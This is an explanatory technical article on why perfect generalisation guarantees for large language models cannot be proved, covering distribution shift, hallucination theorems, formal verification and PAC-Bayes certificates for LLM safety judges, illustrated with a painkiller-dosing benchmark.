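# Limits of generalisation guarantees for large language models, and the evidence that should support their use in high-risk domains

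## What generalisation means and what a guarantee would have to promise

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that developers train to produce text, using very large collections of existing text. Generalisation means performing well on inputs that nobody used to build or test the model. Nearly everything an LLM does after release depends on generalisation, because users rarely type exactly what the developers tried. A guarantee is a statement about the model's future behaviour that is proved from stated assumptions. Researchers can prove some guarantees about LLMs, but they can't prove that a model will never be wrong, which is the guarantee a patient or a defendant would most want.

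*Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026) evaluates a system that answers patients' questions about psychiatric drugs and was trained only on patient education material. A simpler system would only tell people whether they may take another dose of a painkiller. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests eight LLMs on 230 such questions, most of them from Reddit. Its benchmark, DoseBench, covers acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen. Two annotators used the product labels to mark each proposed dose as permitted, prohibited or impossible to judge from the question. One person asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini approved because it checked only the daily total of 4,000 mg, and missed the benchmark's limit of 1,000 mg for a single dose.

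Before a hospital offers such a system to patients, it would want to know how often the system approves a dose that the label forbids. It would also want to know which questions were used to estimate that rate, whether its own patients ask similar ones, and whether the rate will still hold next year.

### Error on a sample and error in use

Training data are the examples developers use to set a model's parameters. Test data are examples that evaluators keep out of training and use only to measure performance. Both come from some distribution, meaning the set of possible cases and the probability of each. If x is a question and y its correct answer, the distribution p(x, y) is the product of p(x), how often people ask x, and p(y | x), how likely y is to be the right answer to x.

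Samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another. A hundred questions come close to this if each is from a different, randomly chosen patient, but not if they all come from ten patients, because each patient tends to ask repeatedly about the same drug in the same words.

The average error on a sample is the number of failures divided by the number of test questions. The average error in use, or failure rate, is the probability of a failure on the next question a real user asks. Evaluators can count the first but only estimate the second, and the estimate is sound when the test questions are an i.i.d. sample from actual use. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies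 statistical models to the difference between the two errors. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the report separates benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, across a broader population of similar questions.

An average also depends on what counts as a failure. On DoseBench, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B answered similar shares of questions correctly (54.3% and 53.0%), but GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2% of the prohibited doses and Qwen2.5-14B only 14.0%. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 49.6% and approved no prohibited doses, but it would also have rejected every permitted one. A guarantee about "error" therefore means little until someone specifies the requirement an output has to meet.

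### Three promises

A guarantee of perfect generalisation would mean that a system never fails on any input. For the medicines assistant, it would mean never approving a dose above the label's limit, whoever asks and however they phrase the question. A single counterexample refutes such a guarantee, as the 2,000 mg answer does for GPT-4o-mini. Even a long list of successes is not enough to establish it.

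A weaker promise bounds the failure rate on inputs like those tested. A hospital might state that, on questions of the kind its adult patients sent last spring, the assistant wrongly approves a dose at most once in 200 answers. One wrong approval does not refute this. The statement normally carries a confidence level, since the evaluators' sample may by chance have contained unusually few failures. The failure rate is also an average, so it can hide a much higher rate in one group of patients. For example, a hospital would see an overall failure rate of 1% if the assistant failed 0.5% of the time for the 95% of patients with healthy livers and 10.5% of the time for the 5% with liver disease.

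The remaining promise is a limit on the failure rate after conditions change. Suppose the hospital opens the assistant to its children's clinic, or a manufacturer starts to sell a stronger tablet. The hospital would like to say in advance that wrong approvals will stay below, for example, one in 100. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), part of a line of theory that seeks such results, bounds a model's error under the new distribution using its error under the old one and a measure of how far the two differ. Somebody has to measure that difference or assume a limit on it, and the difference includes any change in what the correct answers are. A hospital that has seen no questions from the children's clinic has little data for measuring it.

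### How conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as a breakdown of the i.i.d. assumption between training and test data. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which part of the distribution changes, a scheme that fits the medicines assistant well.

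Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the distribution of outputs for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, in the cold season patients begin to ask about combined remedies that contain paracetamol. The dosing rules have not changed, but the evaluators did not test these questions.

When the correct answer to the same input changes, p(y | x) changes, which is usually called concept shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as an example. There are many more in medicine, because new evidence repeatedly overturns old recommendations, and all eight LLMs that *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) examined had memorised outdated medical knowledge. Giving a model the current guideline only partly solves the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical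 knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations and gave 14 models the updated evidence. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses but fully incorporated it in only 58.5%. The gap between recognition and full incorporation was still 20.1 percentage points in the strongest model.

New users change the make-up of the population. If pᵢ is the distribution of cases from group i, test cases come from the mixture Σ αᵢ pᵢ and deployment cases come from Σ βᵢ pᵢ, where the groups' shares αᵢ and βᵢ differ. This change is harder to handle when a group was absent from the test (αᵢ = 0). DoseBench covers only adult dosing, so a hospital could not use a good score on it to judge how well the system answers parents who ask on behalf of a child.

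A new task mix follows the same formula, with kinds of question in place of kinds of people. Its effect can be large even when the model behaves exactly as before. Kousar and colleagues report how often each model was right on permitted doses, on prohibited doses, and on questions that lacked key information or needed clinical judgement. Reweighting those rates for two OpenAI models gives the accuracy each would have if the mix changed and nothing else did:

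| Permitted / prohibited / cannot judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6-terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32% / 50% / 18% (the benchmark's own mix) | 54% | 55% |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 72% | 53% |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 39% | 64% |

The two models look interchangeable on the benchmark. But a pharmacy whose customers mostly ask about ordinary, permitted doses would find GPT-4o-mini clearly more accurate, while one whose customers leave out half the facts would find it clearly less accurate. A test result therefore needs an operational profile, which lists the tasks and conditions a system meets in use and how often each occurs.

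This field's vocabulary is not settled. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* uses "label shift" to mean a change in how common each correct answer is, as in the table above. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on natural language processing, uses the same term for what most others call concept shift.

### Why language models make this harder

Much of the theory was developed for classifiers. A chest X-ray classifier, for example, takes an image in a fixed format and returns one of a few labels, usually the same label for the same image. LLMs differ from such classifiers in several ways.

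LLMs accept open-ended inputs. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared answers to pairs of questions about patient records that differed in wording but not in meaning. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly in their first wording. In 38 of 1,664 pairs (2.3%), it was right on one wording and wrong on the other. That rate is low, but evaluators cannot list every wording that patients will use, and a test normally contains only one. Users can also change the task through the prompt. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* points out that this makes a change of task a different type of shift, one that the model may handle without further training. This flexibility is much of the appeal of LLMs, but it also means that the distribution of inputs has no natural boundary. For example, a patient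 can paste a discharge letter into the medicines assistant and ask what to do next.

LLM outputs vary between runs because most systems choose each piece of text partly at random. Kousar and colleagues asked every question five times and measured how many of the five answers matched the most common one. The average ranged from 80.5% to 93.6% across the models. The most consistent model, GPT-5.6-terra, was right on only 54.8% of questions, so consistency was no sign of correctness. The researchers measured accuracy by scoring the most common of the five answers, but a patient ordinarily gets only one answer. Suppose the system wrongly approves a dose on one run in ten for a particular question. Taking the most common of five answers will almost always hide this error, but if ten patients ask that question, the chance that at least one of them receives the wrong approval is about 65%. A failure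 rate for an LLM therefore has to average over runs as well as questions.

Often no single answer is correct. A sound explanation of how to start an antidepressant, for example, may share few words with the reference answer in a test set. *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of medical LLMs in several languages, therefore has graders rate clinical safety separately from agreement with the reference. One of its scales runs from 1, for an answer clearly opposed to scientific and clinical consensus, to 5, for one fully in line with it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* allows for uncertain answers by treating y as a draw from p(y | x), whereas older theory often assumed a fixed function that assigns each input one right answer. This is more realistic, but somebody still has to judge the outputs. Even on DoseBench, which covers the relatively clear-cut topic of painkiller doses,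 two annotators using three possible labels and a shared guide disagreed on 8 of the 230 questions.

### What "high-risk" means

In ordinary use, a high-risk domain is a field where a wrong output can seriously harm someone's health, rights, liberty or livelihood. Medicine and law are the standard examples. The European Union's AI Act applies the term more narrowly, to particular systems and uses rather than whole fields. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes high-risk uses as those that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring.

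The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can legally count as high-risk. The first is that the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and those laws require an outside body to assess that product. The second is that the system's use is listed in Annex III. A system in this second group is exempt if its provider shows that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

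Medical devices come under Annex I, but according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), they are high-risk on that basis only if they also require outside assessment. The medicines assistant is therefore high-risk in law if it counts as a medical device that needs such assessment. It may not be if it counts as general health information, although a wrong dose would do the same damage.

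The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 so that they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that providers could use to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by October 2026.

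The Act was still a draft when Hung, Ben Rim and colleagues (2023) tested several LLMs on medical and legal tasks in *Walking a Tightrope* and judged them unready for such work. They expected better models and better metrics to help, but wrote of the "near impossibility of achieving absolute quality assurance". They urged their colleagues to look beyond generalisation and asked what else researchers should explore and provide to make a model suitable for a high-risk domain if nobody can guarantee that it will generalise perfectly.

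## Why correct behaviour on every future input cannot be guaranteed

There are four main arguments that nobody can guarantee perfect generalisation, each starting from different premises. Each has a good reply. The replies don't restore the guarantee, but they show which assumptions a weaker one would need.

### No free lunch

Suppose a toy version of the medicines assistant asks three yes/no questions before it permits a dose of paracetamol. There are eight possible sets of answers, and the developers know the correct decision for five of them:

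| Liver disease? | Dose in the last four hours? | Other product with paracetamol today? | Permit the dose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | unknown |
| no | yes | yes | unknown |
| yes | yes | yes | unknown |

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to fill in the three unknown decisions, and all eight fit the five known ones. Whatever the system predicts for the three unseen cases, it gets all three right in one of the eight ways, two right in three, one right in three, and none right in one. Averaged over all eight, it gets 1.5 out of 3 right, the same as tossing a coin. A better learning method doesn't raise this average, because the counts are the same for every prediction.

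The no-free-lunch theorem is the general form of this result. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that every learning method averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes/no problems (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem*). A later version states that for every learning method, there is some task on which it will probably do badly while another method gets everything right.

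Most people would object that the three unknown decisions are obviously all "no", because the known rows fit the rule "permit the dose only if all three answers are no", and this is also the best reply to the theorem. Wolpert's average gives all eight completions equal weight, including one in which a patient with liver disease may take a dose because they have already taken another paracetamol product. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) criticises this equal weighting mainly because it implies that training data provide no evidence about the unseen cases.

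Goldblum and colleagues argue that the real world is much more orderly than random data. They measure order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. At most about one in 500,000 random strings can be shortened by even 20 bits, yet the researchers could compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried. They also found that models are biased towards simple patterns. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave much higher probability to number sequences that follow simple rules, and even language models with random, untrained parameters had some of this bias.

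The theorem therefore shows that a guarantee needs an assumption about how unseen cases relate to seen ones, and that the seen cases alone cannot prove this assumption. It doesn't show that LLMs generalise badly. A preference for simple rules usually helps, but it can mislead. For example, a system that has learned that two medicines are each safe alone might infer that they are safe together, which would be dangerously wrong for some pairs.

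### When the cases change

A hospital needs further assumptions if the cases in use come from a different distribution than the test cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what these are for systems that give yes/no answers, such as permitting or refusing a dose. Apart from a term for sampling error, their bound is:

error in use ≤ error on the test distribution + ½D + λ

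D measures the distance between the distribution of test inputs and the distribution of inputs in use. Any two rules that the system could have learned disagree at some rate on test inputs and at some rate on inputs in use. D is twice the largest difference between these two rates across all such pairs of rules.

Evaluators can estimate D without knowing any correct answers by training a classifier to tell test questions from questions asked in use. If the best classifier of a suitable type does no better than chance, D is 0. If it is right 60% of the time on each set, ½D is 0.2, and the bound rises by 20 percentage points. Suppose every parent writing to a children's clinic mentions "my son" or "my daughter", and no test question does. A classifier could then separate the two sets perfectly, so ½D would be 1 and the bound would be vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing. This would happen even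 if the assistant answered every parent correctly.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on the test distribution and error in use that any single rule of the permitted type can achieve. It is large when the same question needs different answers in the two settings. Suppose one question in ten, in both the adult clinic and the children's clinic, is just "Is 1,000 mg OK?" The correct answer is yes for most adults and no for a small child. Any fixed rule gets that tenth of the questions wrong in one of the two clinics, so λ is at least 0.1. To estimate λ, evaluators need correct answers for cases from use, which they do not have before deployment.

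The sampling term can also be large. It depends on the number of unlabelled questions from each setting and on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the permitted rules are. With a VC dimension of 10, 10,000 questions from each setting and 95% confidence, it adds 57 percentage points. A class of rules rich enough to include an LLM would have a far higher VC dimension.

A better learning method would not remove the need for such assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied methods that have labelled examples from the old setting but only unlabelled ones from the new. They considered three assumptions: the inputs in the two settings are similar, one rule works well in both, and the correct answer to any given input stays the same (covariate shift). If either of the first two is dropped, no method is guaranteed to succeed under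 the remaining two.

Correct behaviour on new inputs cannot be guaranteed even when the correct answers stay fixed. Children's dosing rules, for example, can stay the same for decades, but a system that has only seen adult questions will still not have learned them. A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. However, researchers have found pairs of tasks for which the available data look identical, yet this reweighting greatly improves the results on one task and badly damages them on the other.

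More data is not always a practical solution. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that, even under very strong assumptions about how the training and deployment settings are related, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled, which makes them cheaper to collect.

The impossibility theorems are worst-case results, and real settings are often closely related. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues give the example of email users, who receive very different messages but mostly agree on what counts as spam. The theorems also apply only when nobody has labelled any cases from the new setting. If doctors label a random sample of questions from the children's clinic, the hospital can estimate the error there directly, without D or λ. But those labels describe the clinic as it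 was when the questions were collected, so the hospital faces the same problem after the next change.

### Facts that appear only once

Models would make some errors even if nothing ever changed and their training text contained no mistakes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved this for one kind of model and one kind of fact. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often in natural text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes models towards calibration because it trains them to predict text accurately.

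A birthday example illustrates the proof. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once as the probability that the next item will be new. By this estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. To be calibrated, the model has to state birthdays it has not seen about 20% of the time. But it cannot infer these birthdays from its training text, and only one date in 365 is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

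For 99% of training sets, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The bound is useful only when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, as with statements about who ate what for lunch, where and when. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for each true one, so the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points and the bound is vacuous. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a tighter version that also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. In the example above, this version implies that a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time.

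Kalai and Vempala's result also assumes that, given the training data, no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) restates their bounds and notes that a version with weaker assumptions about these probabilities becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough.

Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training text, or about facts that follow a rule, such as sums. They mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases. Their theorem doesn't explain why a model would get well-known judgments wrong, because those appear in many documents. It applies better to facts recorded on a single web page, such as the outcome of an obscure hearing.

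Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues explain that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", which have been through pretraining alone. They describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated, because it never produces the new statements that natural text would contain. The lower bound therefore doesn't apply to it. Training after pretraining can move an LLM in the same direction, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated after it.

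Released models still hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

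"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure would average 0.5, so it should answer.

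Abstention helps a system avoid false statements, but a medicines assistant that always said "I don't know" would be useless. The database system can be both correct and useful only for questions on its list. Patients write in their own words, so some part of the system has to decide whether "ok to double up tonight?" matches a listed question, and that part has to generalise. Abstention can therefore make errors rarer, and developers can sometimes prove a limit on how often they will occur, but a system that accepts free text can still make them.

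### An argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, set out to prove something more general, which would apply to LLMs whether or not they are calibrated. Their argument has four premises:

- An LLM is a computable function: a program that always finishes and returns some text.
- Every input has exactly one correct output, and some computable function f gives it.
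- The model learns about f only from examples of inputs and their correct outputs.
- The model hallucinates if it differs from f on even one input.

The proof uses a method called diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all the possible inputs. Then define f so that its answer to input 0 differs from model 0's answer, its answer to input 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. With yes/no answers, the start of the list might look like this:

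| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer f | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues also construct another f, whose answer to the nth input differs from the answers of the first n models, so each model is wrong on every input from some point onwards. They conclude that LLMs cannot eliminate their own hallucinations and should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases or human control.

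The argument has some exceptions. A model that never answers questions from outside its training data doesn't hallucinate. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that get information about f from sources other than training examples, such as an assistant that looks up the drug label.

A more basic weakness is that Xu and colleagues build f from the models' own answers so that those answers are wrong, whereas drug labels aren't written to contradict a model. The proof shows that no model is right in every conceivable world, which is much weaker than showing that a given model will be wrong in ours. Some of their other examples are less artificial, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, though patients don't ask for such lists. This task takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than that must fail once n is large enough.

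Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version, but argue that it matters little in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can still have a tiny probability. For example, suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question numbered above 20 has infinitely many errors, but users would see an error only about once in a million questions.

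Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, a suitable method can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. The result assumes that the training inputs are an i.i.d. sample of the inputs in use and that all the training answers are acceptable. Their proof uses a program that memorises every training example and looks up each new question. With enough examples, the memorised set will include almost every question that users ask.

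This takes an enormous amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues use a form of the no-free-lunch theorem to prove that, in the worst case, no other method could manage with much less data unless it assumed something about language. Real language is highly structured, so they do not suggest that real models need this much.

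Their reply refutes the claim that computability theory makes LLMs unfit for practical use. But they offer only a low failure rate under unchanged conditions, and they accept that whether such a rate is good enough depends on the field. At one error in a million answers, a service that answered ten million dosing questions a year would still make about ten errors a year.

### When a program can check each answer

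All four arguments are about relying on a model's answers without checking them. Sometimes a program can check each answer before anyone uses it, and then how the model generalises matters much less. Such a check requires a formal specification, which is an exact, machine-readable statement of what counts as correct.

Mathematical proof is the clearest case. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an LLM invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine an LLM. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof that its model Claude wrote in 11 days in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People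 can trust the result without reading the whole proof, but someone has to confirm that the final statement in Lean is Fermat's theorem.

The same approach works for some software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to 239 test programs that call the libraries, and the properties include exiting normally without a crash or memory error. The proofs hold for inputs under 64 MB on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

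Within those limits, the proofs cover every possible input, which ordinary testing cannot do. But they apply only to the libraries and don't guarantee anything about Claude. Claude might fail to find a proof for another library, which would then have no guarantee. The proofs also cover only the properties in the specification. For example, a tax program could be proved never to crash and still calculate the wrong tax for everyone.

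Parts of medicine and law can have specifications of this kind. For example, a few lines of code could apply DoseBench's paracetamol limits, and would have rejected the 2,000 mg dose that GPT-4o-mini approved. A program could look up every case cited in a legal brief, and would have caught the invented cases that the lawyers cited.

Most questions that patients and clients ask are harder to specify, partly because the input often leaves out facts that decide the answer. Kalai and colleagues note that some errors are impossible to detect from the prompt and response alone. If a patient doesn't mention her liver disease, for example, the checker can't account for it. Even when the facts are there, something has to convert "two of the strong ones after lunch" into milligrams before the code can check it. If an LLM does this, the check is only as reliable as the LLM's conversion.

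In other cases, nobody can write down exactly what a correct answer is. Xu and colleagues worked in a simplified formal world because defining correctness in the real one is still an open problem. Whether a patient should start an antidepressant depends on how she weighs the possible benefits against the side effects, and on clinical evidence that keeps changing. Legal rules often use words such as "reasonable", and lawyers can disagree about how such a word applies to a case until a court decides. A program can confirm that the cases in a brief exist, but not that they support the client's argument.

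## What statistical guarantees certify and what they assume

A hospital may be able to prove a limit on how often its system fails even when no program can check each answer. Researchers have developed two main ways to do this for language models. Compression bounds give a tighter limit on a model's error the fewer bits it takes to describe what the model learned. Conformal prediction removes the least certain parts of a model's answers without changing the model. Both methods need a sample of cases with known correct answers, and their guarantees hold only for new cases from the same source.

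### Why a short description limits error

A model that developers fixed before anyone looked at the sample may, by luck, make fewer errors on the sample than in use. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, shows that with n independent cases, the probability that the error rate in use exceeds the sample error rate by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). With 792 cases, there is at most a 5% chance of a gap above 4.4 percentage points.

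The inequality doesn't apply if developers choose the model using the same sample. If they try a thousand models and keep the one with the fewest errors, they may well keep a lucky one. A compression bound corrects for this in four steps:

1. Write every model that training could produce as a string of bits, so that no model's string is the start of another's. The length of a model's string is its description length, b.
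2. Choose a total probability δ that the bound may be wrong, and give each model a share of it equal to 2⁻ᵇ. A 3-bit model gets an eighth of δ. For strings of this kind, the shares never add up to more than the whole.
3. Set Hoeffding's probability equal to each model's share, so that exp(−2nε²) = δ × 2⁻ᵇ.
4. Solve for ε.

The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample:

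error in use ≤ sample error + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The bound covers all the models at once, so developers can train on the sample however they like and apply the formula to whichever model they end up with. With δ = 0.05, a description of 80 bits and 792 cases, the added term is about 19 percentage points. With 28 million bits and 300,567 cases, it is about 570 percentage points, so the second bound is vacuous.

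Memorisation explains the difference. A model needs about 792 bits to memorise 792 random yes/no labels. If an 80-bit model gets most of the labels right, it has probably found a pattern that also holds for new cases. A model with 28 million bits has about 93 bits for each of its training cases, more than enough to memorise every label. It may still generalise well, but the formula can't rule out memorisation.

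These bounds belong to the PAC-Bayes family, and the formula above is its simplest member. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". "Bayes" refers to the shares, which work like a prior, the weight each model receives before anyone sees the data.

### Bounds on predicting the next token

An LLM's parameters take up billions of bits, so for a long time all such bounds for LLMs were vacuous. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) computed the first non-vacuous ones in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained a model with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, but adjusted only a small set of values from which they could rebuild all the others. Their bound shows that the model's first guess at the next token (a word or part of a word) is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The restriction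 made the model much worse at predicting text than the same design trained in the ordinary way, and its writing was often ungrammatical. However, the bound for the ordinary model was vacuous.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, soon improved on this by counting each token, rather than each document, as a data point. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so the paper replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows for this dependence. The text collection had 1.2 trillion tokens, so even a large model's description is short by comparison. LLaMA2-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, takes about 140 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, for which the formula adds about 20 percentage points to the error bound. Under the resulting bound, the model's first guess at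 the next token is wrong at most 58.26% of the time. The bound for the 7-billion-parameter version is lower, at 47.50%, because its much shorter description more than makes up for its weaker predictions.

The token-level bounds limit the error a model would make if the next token after each passage already in the text collection were drawn again. They do not cover new passages, which matters in practice because a patient's question is nearly always a new passage. The researchers argue that the quantity is still informative because, across GPT-2 models of different sizes, it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This correlation is good evidence that the bounds measure something real, but it does not guarantee accuracy on those tasks.

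Predicting the next token is also very different from being factually correct. A model that has learned how people write on health forums will correctly predict many of their false statements. It will also be counted wrong whenever it predicts "pill" and the text has "tablet". Writing 2,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg might change only one token in a long answer, which would hardly affect the average error. Nobody can convert a bound of 47.50% on next-token error into a bound on dangerous advice.

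Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, raise the further objection that these bounds apply to a compressed version of each model, and nobody controls how far it differs from the original. They derive a bound that needs no compression and test it on 30 image-recognition networks, but not on language models. For one network with an error of about 20% on validation images, the bound certifies an error of at most 30%. A simpler answer to the objection is to deploy the compressed version.

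### Certificates for safety judges

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) does this for a task where the error is easier to interpret. In this task, an LLM called a safety judge labels another model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and an error is a label that differs from the one human annotators gave.

The researchers froze the judge's parameters and trained an adaptor, a small set of extra values that changes how the frozen parameters act. On the largest dataset, standard adaptors of a popular type called LoRA took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. The researchers' version, LoRA-GT, needs as little as one trained number per layer of the model. For Llama Guard 3 8B, a judge made by Meta with 32 layers, that is 32 numbers at 2 bits each plus one shared 16-bit scale, or 80 bits in total. The complete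 description is slightly longer because it also records a random seed, its own length and which settings the researchers picked. Picking the best of a thousand settings would add only 10 bits.

Only the adaptor counts towards b, but the certificate covers the errors of the whole judge. The frozen model can be left out of b because it does not depend on which sample the researchers drew. This holds only if the model was never trained on the sample. Lamb and colleagues used public benchmarks, and say they are "not aware" of these being in the models' training data.

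They tested five judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families. Their formula is a refinement of the one above and gives bounds about 1.5 percentage points tighter on average. The ranges below run across the five judges, and the certificates hold with 95% confidence:

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Test error, standard adaptor | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified limit, LoRA-GT |
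| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The certified error limit for the standard adaptor was 100% in every case. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT lowered it to between 16.9% and 22.6%, very close to the measured test error. The researchers also certified the Brier score, the average squared gap between the judge's stated probability and the true label (0 or 1). This score matters when an operator blocks only responses whose stated probability of being unsafe is above a threshold. On BeaverTails, its certified limits were 0.129 to 0.160.

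Storing each number in 2 bits instead of 4 shortens the description but makes the judge less accurate. On average, 2 bits gave better certificates on the two small datasets, and 4 bits gave better ones on the two large datasets, where a few extra bits hardly matter.

The table also shows that LoRA-GT, the adaptor with the guarantee, makes more errors than the standard adaptor. For the smallest Llama Guard model on Egida, the error was 20.4% with LoRA-GT and 11.2% with the standard adaptor, so an operator who chose by certificate alone would deploy the less accurate judge.

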